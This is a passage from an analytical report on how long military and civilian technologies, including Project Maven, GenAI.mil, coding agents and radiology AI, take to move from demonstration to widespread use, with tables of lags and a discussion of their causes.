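The Pentagon paid for the races but then fell behind in developing driverless vehicles. DARPA (2014) listed the information technology and car industries first among the groups driving progress. In *US Military Lags in Push for Robotic Ground Vehicles*, Markoff blamed the lag on restrictions on government spending as well as technical difficulty.

Spending priorities also played a part. The Pentagon planned to spend roughly $4 billion on uncrewed systems in fiscal year 2010, with 93 percent going to aircraft, according to Laird's *Evolving U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Unmanned Systems Research*. That left about $280 million for land and sea systems.

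The Army also had a harder job than Waymo, which could begin in a sunny suburb with wide, well-marked roads and refuse trips anywhere else. A supply truck has to go where the unit is, which may mean driving off-road without a current map while an enemy jams its satellite signal. In January 2006, the truck maker Oshkosh demonstrated technology from its 2005 race entry on one of the Army's standard supply trucks. In 2024, the Army was still paying companies to build prototype self-driving kits for the same type of truck.

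Remotely controlled robots spread much faster. By 2009 US forces had thousands of them in Iraq to inspect and dispose of bombs. A soldier made the decisions from a safe distance, the robot moved slowly over short distances, and losing a robot was far better than losing a person. Laird considered bomb disposal the only job in which ground robots had become mature and accepted.

Ukraine has since extended this approach to the job DARPA had in mind. Its ground robots made 7,511 supply and evacuation trips in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). At that pace the number doubles about every four months. This growth strongly suggests that an army will adopt ground robots quickly when small attack drones make it deadly to drive a truck to the front. Soldiers steer most of the robots remotely, though,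 so the figures are poor evidence that vehicles can drive themselves in battle.

Russia also uses ground robots and loses many. Ukrainian drones had hit more than 3,000 of them in 2026 by mid-September, including over 500 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026). Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports that the total had passed 4,000 by late November, but that the Ukrainian General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. Both counts are approximate at best, since they come from Ukraine and differ widely.

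Ground robots are less advanced in combat than in supply. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) reports that Ukraine recently attacked Russian positions with 28 armed robots and no infantry of its own, and that Russian drones defeated them. Ukraine can try again because it is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. A taxi company could not keep operating with such losses, which is one reason remotely driven carts could reach the front in large numbers while driverless taxi companies were still waiting for permission to use the freeway.

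## Language models in the Pentagon and in civilian work

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. The Pentagon gave its whole workforce a comparable tool three years later, in December 2025, and within ten months more than two million people used it in a single week. None of the weapons in the earlier cases spread nearly as fast. A chatbot runs on computers the staff already have, whereas Waymo has to buy and maintain a fleet of cars and map the areas where they drive.

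User counts can mislead because they combine three levels of use. Access means people are allowed to use the tool. Occasional use means they use it for a task now and then, while their jobs stay the same. Redesigned work means an organization has changed who does what, so that the model regularly does part of the job. Each level has its own deployment lag, and only redesigned work comes close to widespread use.

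### Project Maven's first months

The Pentagon had already moved quickly with an older kind of AI. In April 2017, Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven to help analysts search drone video with neural networks. Officials planned to have the software in a war zone by the end of the year, according to the Department of War's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Allen (2017) reports that analysts were using the software against ISIS in early December, just over six months after the project received funding.

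Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data and where a mistake would not kill anyone. Counting cars and people in video fitted that description, and the drones, cameras and analysts were already in service. The project's six founding members, none of them AI experts, gave analysts unfinished versions of the software and corrected it in response to their complaints. The project still needed people to label more than 150,000 images by hand, and the team had to assemble its own computing clusters because the Pentagon's cloud was not designed for training neural networks. The project cost about $70 million.

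Counting from 2017 makes the Pentagon look faster than it was. A neural network built at the University of Toronto showed how well the technology could recognize images in 2012, when it won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. The first military use came five years after that demonstration, and most of that time passed before anyone started a program.

### From drone video to a funded program

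Google, an early partner, left Maven in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over as the main contractor and built the Maven Smart System, which puts drone video, satellite images, troop locations and other data on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how an officer can select an object the software has detected, compare the aircraft available to attack it and order the strike in one program. Officers previously moved the information by hand between eight or nine systems.

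The budget process delayed Maven too. In 2022 the Pentagon decided to split the project between its mapping agency and its new AI office, but Congress had passed only a stopgap budget. That October, a senior official told a symposium that the stopgap was the only thing preventing the full move, according to Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*.

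Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The doubling time rose from about six months in the first period to about eight in the second, even though a war with Iran had begun in between. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorized staff at every level of the commands it covers.

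The Maven Smart System was in use well before it gained formal status as a program of record, which is an approved program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Palantir says Maven first became one in 2023, at the mapping agency, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the system itself a program of record by the end of September (DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026)). It is unclear whether they met the deadline. Every combatant command was already using the system at the time of the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). As with the Predator, a forecaster who relied on the official date would think the system arrived years later than it did.

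The best evidence that Maven has changed how people work comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the speed of the 2003 Iraq war targeting team, which had more than 2,000. These exercises were capability demonstrations under conditions the Army chose. In the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS calls the first figure ten times what was possible before. The number of targets also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within reach and how long planners have prepared, so it doesn't measure the software's contribution alone.

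### Claude in Maven and the dispute over terms

In a 2023 video, Palantir used an invented scenario to show how an officer might question a language model about a battlefield and receive proposed plans. In November 2024 the company announced that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks. According to press reports, the military used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran, about three years after the video.

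It is hard to establish how much the model influenced the fighting. An unnamed official quoted in a recent book on Maven said language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of the gains from image recognition. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI" and that AI helps them choose when to strike (DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026)). That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's public demonstration in March, in which an object detected by the software became a target within a few clicks. Michael may have meant lists prepared in advance, while the demonstration showed targets that appear during a battle.

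Claude's place in Maven then came under threat for reasons unrelated to its performance. When Anthropic and the Pentagon renegotiated a 2025 contract, the Pentagon asked for the right to "any lawful use" of the model. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which required Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

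Judge Rita Lin ruled in August 2026 that the designation was unlawful. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Michael responded that the company was still designated a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

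Claude had been the only model of its kind in Maven. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. But Michael said that connecting a model to those networks takes a lot of work and that he could not simply turn on a replacement.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's website for commercial AI models, open to more than three million troops, civilian employees and contractors. It launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would follow soon, but the dispute with Anthropic ended the plan to add Claude, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

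The other two took until 31 August 2026. OpenAI had announced its part in February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June one of its officials still expected a launch in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). That forecast, made about a month ahead, was wrong by eight weeks, even though the model was already one of the most widely used products in the world.

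GenAI.mil grew very fast by any count. The figures below come from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*; DefenseScoop (2026); the Chief Digital and AI Office (2026); and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The December figure is Michael's.

| Date | Reported number | What it counts |
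|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | Pentagon staff using AI around the launch |
| February 2026 | Over 1 million | Different people since launch |
| April 2026 | Over 1.2 million | Different people since launch |
| June 2026 | Over 1.6 million | People who had ever used it |
| September 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

In June Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". The AI office's figures rule that out, at least for GenAI.mil. The office reported that 1.6 million people had written "tens of millions of prompts" in six months. Even 90 million prompts would be only 56 per person, or about two a week. Many people joined partway through, and some run automated agents that need few prompts, but most users were clearly occasional ones.

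The September figure of two million is more impressive, since it is well over half of the eligible staff, but it doesn't measure how much of their work the models do. Michael's examples were writing job descriptions and drafting a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. The Department of War lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for ChatGPT. Nobody has published a study of the time saved, and only 50,000 people had signed up for training by June.

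GenAI.mil's models are approved for sensitive information but not for anything classified, which excludes most work on operations. The Pentagon can't use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data, so it needs its own. It has asked Congress for close to $30 billion for computing in fiscal year 2027. GenAI.mil spread in months because it didn't need these data centers or this funding, while classified uses have to wait for construction and the yearly budget.

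### How many civilian workers and firms use AI

Civilian workers had access earlier, and most of them use AI only occasionally or not at all. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites a Gallup survey in which about 40 percent of American employees used AI at work in 2025, twice the share in 2023. But that figure includes anyone who uses it at least a few times a year. In Gallup's survey for the last quarter of 2025, 12 percent of employees used AI daily, 26 percent used it at least a few times a week, and about half never used it.

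Figures for firms depend even more on how the question is worded. In August 2025 the US Census Bureau found that nearly 10 percent of firms were using AI to produce goods or services, up from about 4 percent two years earlier. When the bureau changed the question late that year to ask about any business function, the share rose to roughly 17 percent. Most of that increase came from the new wording, so a forecaster comparing the old and new figures could mistake it for a surge in adoption.

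Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 17 percent of firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI in 2025, compared with 55 percent of those with 250 or more. Part of the gap exists because a firm with thousands of employees counts as a user even if only one department has adopted AI.

The gap between countries is even wider. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

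Usage records show more than surveys do about how deeply people use AI. Appel and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, analyzed conversations with Claude and found that the share in which people handed over a complete task rose from 27 to 39 percent in eight months. Among businesses that had connected Claude to their own software, 77 percent of uses were automated in this or a similar sense, compared with about half for people using the chat website. These businesses are early adopters with programmers on staff, so they are a poor guide to the average firm. Even they had trouble with complicated tasks, because the model needed information scattered around the company. Collecting it can mean paying for new databases and changing how people record their work.

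### Coding

Programmers have adopted language models most widely. In June 2021, GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, previewed Copilot, which used an OpenAI model to suggest the next few lines as a programmer typed. It went on general sale a year later. In the 2023 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 44 percent of respondents were using AI tools. By mid-2025, 51 percent of professional respondents were using them every day. If the volunteers who answer such surveys are typical, half the profession was using AI tools daily about four years after the demonstration.

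Coding agents, which plan a task, edit files and run tests with little help, spread faster. The startup Cognition demonstrated one, Devin, in March 2024. Devin fixed about 14 percent of the problems in a test based on real software faults. In the mid-2025 survey, 31 percent of programmers used agents at all. CSIS noted in 2026 that many technology companies said agents did most of their software development, with engineers supervising. The companies have an interest in saying so, and some sell the agents. Even allowing for considerable exaggeration, the change came roughly two years after a demonstration in which the agent failed on most problems.

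| Work | Demonstration | Lag to access | Lag to common use | Lag to redesigned work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military image analysis | ImageNet, 2012 | 5 years | No comparable figure | Up to 14 years, in the Iran war |
| Pentagon office work | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 3 years | Nearly 4 years, for use by most staff in one week | No evidence yet |
| Code suggestions | Copilot, June 2021 | 1 year | 4 years, for daily use by half of professionals | Not applicable, since the programmer still writes the code |
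| Coding agents | Devin, March 2024 | Under 1 year | Over 1 year, for any use by 31 percent | About 2 years, at many technology companies |

Agents benefited from the earlier adoption of coding assistants, which the table does not show. By 2024 most programmers had used Copilot or a similar tool, and their employers had settled questions about security and payment. A forecaster who took two years as the normal lag for a new profession would leave out the three years of preparation.

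### Radiology

In medicine, the gap between approving a tool and redesigning work around it can be large. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose students had built the network that won ImageNet, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected deep learning to outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and ten years have now passed.

By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most do one narrow job, such as finding a bleed in a brain scan. In a 2024 survey of European radiologists, 48 percent were using AI in their practice, up from 20 percent in 2018.

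Demand for radiologists grew anyway. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to Mousa (2025) in *The algorithm will see you now*. The Mayo Clinic, which uses AI heavily, had over 400 radiologists that year, 55 percent more than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

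Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time reading images and the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI did all the reading, the other tasks would still take 64 percent of the time, so each radiologist could handle at most about 1.6 times as many scans (1/0.64). If the number of scans then rose by 56 percent, there would still be enough work to keep every radiologist employed.

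Hospitals can save a lot of reading time when they reorganize the work around AI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that method or to one in which AI scored each image and only the riskiest went to two readers. The AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings, and radiologists found 29 percent more cancers in that group. Final results in early 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the other group).

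The trial began in 2021, so that evidence took almost five years to collect. It tested a specialized image network from before ChatGPT. Cancers that screening misses take up to two years to appear, and a better model can't shorten that wait.

### Experiments on productivity

Controlled studies usually find that language models save time, but the gains vary widely and all the models tested are now old. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant based on GPT-3. The agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Beginners improved most, while the most experienced agents became only a little faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

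Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomized trials of Copilot, run in 2022 and 2023 with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Programmers with access completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6 to 46 percent.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found the opposite with experienced programmers in early 2025. Sixteen of them worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. Surveys and officials' anecdotes about time saved, including the 200-hour report to Congress, may be wrong in the same way.

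Saving time on one task doesn't necessarily change the rest of the job. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms an AI assistant built into their email and documents. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers found no change in the amount or mix of tasks they did. Workers can speed up their own email without anyone else's help, but cutting meetings or reassigning duties needs the agreement of colleagues who may not have the tool. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found average time savings of about 3 percent, with no detectable effect on pay or hours through 2024.

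Starting in August 2025, METR repeated its experiment with newer tools, including agents. Returning programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, though neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thought the true gains were probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the tasks where AI helped most were the most likely to be missing. METR decided to redesign the study.

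## What caused the delays across the cases

In eleven cases, from automatic landing to coding agents, the time from a demonstration to first operational use ranges from under a year to 16 years, and two systems are not yet in use. No single cause explains the differences. In the military cases, most of the delay before a program started occurred because of doctrine or because no one in authority wanted the system. Later delays came from a mix of integration, certification and technical problems that had not come up in the demonstration.

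### Dates and intervals

| Case | Demonstration | Program start | First operational use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bombs | 1966 | 1965 | 1968 | 2001 to 2003 |
| Automatic landing in airliners | 1950 | 1954 | 1965 | About 1990 |
| Auto GCAS on the F-16 | 1998 | 2007 | 2014 | By 2020 |
| F-117 | 1977 | 1978 | 1983 | About 1990 |
| Predator | 1994 | 1994 | 1995 | 2008 |
| Driverless taxis (Waymo) | 2007 | 2009 | 2020 | Not yet |
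| Project Maven | 2012 | 2017 | 2017 | About 2026 |
| Chatbots for Pentagon staff | 2022 | No clear date | 2025 | Not yet |
| Coding agents | 2024 | No clear date | 2024 | About 2026, at technology companies |
| Navy carrier drone | 2013 | 2018 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Air Force combat drones | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet | Not yet |

For automatic landing, the program start is the year the RAF asked for the system. For Maven and coding agents, widespread use means the software has changed how organizations work, which is a looser test than counting bombs.

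| Interval | Completed cases | Shortest | Middle value | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration to program start | 9 | Program began a year earlier | 4 years | 9 years |
| Program start to first use | 7 | Under 1 year | 5 years | 11 years |
| Demonstration to first use | 9 | Under 1 year | 5 years | 16 years |
| First use to widespread use | 7 | 2 years | 9 years | 34 years |

Both unfinished drone programs were demonstrated more than six years ago, so including them raises the median lag to first use from five years to six. The choice of dates can have a larger effect on individual cases. The Predator's lag grows from one year to nine if it is measured from the first flight of its ancestor Amber in 1986. The lag for automatic landing grows from 15 years to 22 if it counts as in use only once Tridents could land in fog.

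A forecaster who guessed five years from demonstration to first use for all nine finished cases would have been wrong by an average of 4.9 years. Knowing when a program started helps somewhat. In the seven cases with known dates for the demonstration, program start and first use, the best single guess is off by an average of 5.1 years when counted from the demonstration and 3.6 years when counted from program start. If a new system were demonstrated this month, the nine cases would be consistent with first use at any time up to 2042. They also exclude systems such as the Airborne Laser, which worked in its test but never reached a military unit.

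### Integration

Integration caused delays when a new capability worked and had funding, but users had to wait for something else it depended on. The two generations of F-16 are a good comparison because the same service was installing the same collision-avoidance system in both. The older aircraft, which needed new processors, were expected to get it six years after the newer ones. Reserve and National Guard units flew most of the older aircraft and may have had lower priority, so integration may not account for all six years.

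Integration gets harder when several organizations have to cooperate. In December 1982, DARPA tested Assault Breaker, a system for destroying tanks far behind enemy lines. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Lippitz and colleagues, 2003) reports that an airborne radar guided a missile to a field with five tanks, where it released five small homing weapons that made five direct hits. The Army and Air Force then developed the parts separately. The radar aircraft and the missile both served in the 1991 Gulf War, but 20 years after the test the homing weapons were only starting to reach units and nobody had fielded the combined system.

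Van Atta and colleagues contrast this with the F-117, which a single service bought from a single contractor. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of integration, because Assault Breaker would also have taken over a core mission of existing aircraft, and the officials who started it had left office before the final test.

Other countries have made slow progress on similar systems. The National Interest's *Precision Strike* attributes this partly to a lack of investment and partly to the difficulty of making guided weapons, sensors, navigation and command networks work together.

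### Certification

Automatic landing is the best evidence that certification caused delays, because it entered use earlier under one approving authority than under another. The RAF accepted it 11 years before British European Airways got the equivalent approval, and certification can explain at most eight of those years.

Automatic landing is the only one of the eleven cases in which certification clearly delayed deployment by several years. That may reflect the choice of cases, since most are military and the US armed forces approve their own equipment. They still have to test it, though. The F-16 office spent four years preparing Auto GCAS for the aircraft, and part of that time could reasonably count as certification.

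Approval can also be temporary. Waymo's cars had carried the public on freeways for a year when California banned them from doing so.

### Budgets

A budget counts as a cause of delay if officials had already decided they wanted the system but work stopped or waited for money. This happened to Project Maven in 2022, when a stopgap budget held up its transfer to new offices. Budgets did not delay Auto GCAS, because the Air Force could easily have afforded to start the program years earlier.

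Budgets play a larger role in the research literature. Riposo, McKernan and Duran (2014), in *Prolonged cycle times and schedule growth in defense acquisition*, list unstable funding as one of three main reasons for delay, along with technical risk and unrealistic initial assumptions. They summarize other authors' claims without assessing those claims. Studies of schedule delay also tend to examine existing programs, so they are likely to miss systems that waited years for a program to start.

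The Navy's abandoned strike drone, UCLASS, shows how hard it is to separate a lack of money from a lack of interest. For fiscal year 2016, Congress more than doubled the Navy's request for the program and told the Navy to build a version that could enter defended airspace. Congress also authorized money the Navy did not want for the X-47B. In *Innovation Lost*, Turner and Wickert (2016), two students at the National Defense University, conclude that the Navy's resistance ended the strike drone program, not a lack of funding.

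This is only partly convincing, because extra money for one year of development doesn't pay for a fleet. The Navy had capped the price at $150 million for enough aircraft to keep one patrol going around the clock. Turner and Wickert themselves estimate that this meant about $75 million per aircraft, for a drone about as hard to detect as crewed stealth fighters that cost substantially more. The Navy reasonably feared that it could not afford the drone, regardless of what its pilots thought of the idea.

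Tight budgets do not seem to slow new systems much. According to a reviewer of *Winning the Next War* (1991), the Harvard political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen found that they do not make innovation harder. Turner and Wickert give examples from the cuts after the Korean War. The Atlas missile became operational in 1959, five years after the government gave it the highest national priority, and the Polaris submarine missile took only four years to develop. The F-117 program began during the cuts after Vietnam. Evidently, a high-priority system can get money even when the overall budget is shrinking.

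### Doctrine

Doctrine caused delays when a service could have had a working system but ignored it, asked for something different, or acted only after a new leader or mission appeared. Auto GCAS was delayed for nine years, until a defense secretary ordered the services to halve their accidents. After the X-47B landed on a carrier, the Navy spent almost three years arguing over what a carrier drone was for.

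The most revealing comparison is between the F-117 stealth aircraft and the Sea Shadow, an experimental ship that used the aircraft's stealth technology. Lockheed's secret projects division began work on both in the late 1970s. William Perry backed both against the wishes of the services, and the Pentagon made sure that neither took money from the services' other programs. Van Atta and colleagues report that the Sea Shadow got excellent results in two years of tests, but the Navy never adopted it. The F-117 could attack targets that existing aircraft could not, while the Sea Shadow competed with existing ships.

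Funding also contributed to the delays. When the next administration cut funding for a new destroyer, Navy leaders thought the cut was meant to pay for the Sea Shadow and stopped investing in that ship. But they probably would not have seen the two ships as rivals if they had wanted both.

Two small drones from the 1980s make a similar pair. Both descended from Praeire, a remotely piloted aircraft that DARPA developed in the 1970s. The Army's version, Aquila, became almost ten times more expensive as requirements multiplied, partly because branches of the Army disagreed over which of them would own it. The Army gave up on it in 1987. The other drone, Pioneer, came from Israel. Navy Secretary John Lehman ordered its purchase in 1985, and Pioneers flew nearly 300 missions early in the 1991 Gulf War. Part of Pioneer's advantage was that Israel had already developed it.

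### Demonstrations that were easier than the job

A fifth possible cause is that the builders demonstrated the system on an easier task than the one they wanted it to do. This delayed deployment if engineers had to keep improving the core capability even when they had money and a willing user. Driverless taxis are the clearest case, because Google and Waymo took 11 years to open a public service and spent most of that time on situations that weren't part of the 2007 race.

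Assault Breaker's successor had the same problem. After Assault Breaker hit tanks in a field, DARPA turned to targets that move and hide. US aircraft could not find and destroy Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991 despite a large number of flights. In 2003, Van Atta and colleagues still described weapons that could search for and attack such targets as an "unfilled prospect".

The size of this gap depends partly on how much unreliability users will accept. Commanders used the Predator even though it was unreliable, which an airline could not have done with a landing system. Even a realistic demonstration doesn't guarantee quick use. Auto GCAS passed demanding flight tests, but its program didn't start until nine years later.

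### Causes in sequence and in parallel

The main causes differ by stage. Chatbots and coding agents are missing from this table because they have no clear program start.

| Case | Before program start | Program start to first use | After first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bombs | No delay | Little delay | Integration and doctrine |
| Automatic landing | No urgent customer | Integration, then certification | Certification until 1975, then cost and low demand |
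| Auto GCAS | Doctrine | Integration | Integration |
| F-117 | Little delay | Ordinary development | Unclear |
| Predator | Doctrine, if counted from Amber | Little delay | Shortage of crews and equipment |
| Driverless taxis | Little delay | Job harder than the demonstration | New cities, rare situations and permits |
| Project Maven | No sponsor | Little delay | Integration, and briefly budgets |
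| Navy carrier drone | Doctrine | Manufacturing problems so far | Not reached |
| Air Force combat drones | No sponsor until 2022 | Too early to tell | Not reached |

Removing a cause of delay doesn't always save the time it took. Suppose a new system needs two years to get funding, four for integration, six for certification and five for the service to work out tactics and train crews. If each step has to wait for the one before, the system takes 17 years, and removing any one step saves all the time it took.

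If the last three steps all begin as soon as the money arrives, the system takes eight years, two for funding and six for certification. Eliminating the integration work saves nothing, because certification still takes six years. Eliminating certification saves only one year, because tactics and training still take five. A historian who found that integration took four years would therefore be wrong to conclude that it delayed the system.

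The causes of Auto GCAS's delay mostly came one after another. Engineers could not finish the system until someone funded it, so funding it earlier would have saved most of the nine-year wait. The causes that held back laser-guided bombs between 1972 and 1991 operated at the same time, so cloud would still have limited the bombs' use even if the military had bought more designators.

Managers can sometimes run steps in parallel instead of one after another, as the Air Force did by starting F-117 design studies early. The Navy is taking a larger risk by starting MQ-25 production before testing ends.

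### Horowitz on cost and disruption

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a military innovation spreads more slowly the more money and organizational change it requires, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) explains how to judge each requirement. The financial requirement depends on the cost of each unit and on whether the technology also has commercial uses. The organizational requirement depends on how much adoption disrupts what the force sees as its critical task, or the status of an elite such as fighter pilots.

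The British navy invented aircraft carriers but was committed to battleships, so at first it valued carrier aircraft almost entirely for spotting targets for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan were less committed to battleships and saw that carriers could attack on their own.

Horowitz developed the theory to explain how innovations spread between countries, so applying it to speed within one country stretches it. It still fits several cases. The Navy rejected an expensive strike drone that might have displaced its pilots and bought a tanker that helps them. The Pentagon's chatbots were commercial products that required little reorganization, and they spread in months. Laser-guided bomb kits reached combat quickly, and they cost $3,000 to $4,000, about a tenth of the $35,000 price of the Navy's television-guided Walleye bomb (Air Force Magazine, 2010). The kits then spread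 slowly, which also fits the theory, because the designators were expensive and the bombs devalued a skill that pilots prized.

The theory fits Auto GCAS badly, because a cheap system that left the F-16's missions unchanged should have spread fast. A defender could say that it threatened pilots' authority over their aircraft, but if any objection from pilots counts as disruption, the theory can explain every delay. The F-117 was expensive and purely military, yet it arrived quickly, perhaps because it took no mission away from anyone. Driverless taxis were slow to arrive despite commercial backing, and the theory does little to explain delays when a technology doesn't work well enough yet.

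An organization's capacity for change is also hard to measure. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups to measure how rigid they were, and critics in H-Diplo/ISSF argued that size would be a better measure. Neither would help much here, because the Air Force fielded the F-117 quickly and Auto GCAS slowly, and its age and size can't explain both.

### Rosen on promotion

*Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999) lists three conditions that Rosen considers necessary for innovation: senior officers with a new vision of war, younger officers who want reform, and new career paths that let those younger officers win promotion. In his theory, change is slow because the reformers need time to reach senior posts. The political scientist Barry Posen has a rival theory, that civilians have to force change on the armed forces.

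Posen's theory better explains how the fast systems got started. Perry pushed the F-117, Lehman ordered the Pioneer, and senior officials at the Pentagon and CIA wanted the Predator although no service had asked for it. A defense secretary's order also rescued Auto GCAS. None of these systems had to wait for a generation of officers to rise through the ranks.

Rosen could answer that these are the wrong tests. He defines a major innovation as one that forces a main combat arm to change how it operates and drop or downgrade traditional missions. Fielding a few dozen F-117s did not do that. The slow spread of guided bombs is a fairer test, and the 29 years from the Thanh Hoa raid to the war in Afghanistan are about as long as an officer's career. But those years also brought better designators and satellite guidance, so the timing alone can't show that promotions mattered. A better test would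 compare the promotion rates of officers who championed guided bombs or drones with those of their peers.

Turner and Wickert found that Rosen's theory did not apply to UCLASS, because the Navy had never set up a separate drone organization to compete with its crewed aircraft. The case could also be read as weak support for the theory, since the Navy created no career path for drone officers and did not get a strike drone. The support is weak because services presumably create no career path for most ideas they reject.

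The two theories can also overlap. Turner and Wickert cite an argument that the Air Force seriously accepted armed drones only after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made Norton Schwartz, a transport pilot, its chief of staff. In that account, a civilian forced the change by choosing which officer would lead it.

Both theories focus on senior leaders. Griffin's *Military Innovation Studies* (2017) describes a growing body of research on changes that begin with troops in the field. That research may better explain what happened after Auto GCAS entered service, when ordinary pilots came to trust it because it had saved their colleagues.

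### What eleven chosen cases cannot show

The medians depend heavily on which cases are included. The median lag between demonstration and first use rises from 5 years to 9.5 if Maven, the Pentagon chatbots and coding agents are excluded. The cases were chosen to include both fast and slow systems, so the selection partly explains the wide range, and these figures don't estimate the lag for a typical demonstration.

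Eleven cases are also too few to separate the five causes statistically. Each cause can be present or absent, which makes 32 combinations, and the cases can cover at most 11 of them. The paired comparisons help, but each pair differs in more than one way. The cases are not fully independent either, since Perry backed the F-117, the Sea Shadow and the Predator.

Research on military innovation has similar problems. Isaacson and colleagues built their framework from three cases of successful innovation and acknowledge that these are not enough to test it. Van Atta and colleagues started from systems that had made US forces superior and worked backwards, so their selection favors demonstrations that eventually mattered. Turner and Wickert wrote within months of the decision they criticize, before anyone could know how the tanker would turn out.

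Every case except automatic landing is mainly American, and most of the military ones went through the same Pentagon budget process. A cause that is present in nearly every case can't explain why some systems were faster than others, even if it slowed them all. The two-year budget lead may therefore matter more than these comparisons suggest. Measuring its effect would require comparing these systems with similar ones from countries that fund their armed forces differently.

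## Which causes apply to forecasts of frontier AI deployment

Frontier AI avoids some of the delays that held back weapons and aircraft. A developer can give a finished model to millions of people in a day, so manufacturing matters much less. Formal approval still takes years where a mistake can kill someone. People disagree most about integration, because AI might soon do much of the work of fitting itself into an organization.

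### Manufacturing, approval, spending and habits

Wiring problems and a strike delayed the Navy's tanker, and a shortage of designators limited laser-guided bombing for decades. Chatbots run on computers people already have, so GenAI.mil could reach two million weekly users within ten months. Manufacturing can still delay deployment when AI needs new data centers or machines. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which makes the case for very fast change, concedes that industrial uses face more barriers if they need robots or refitted factories.

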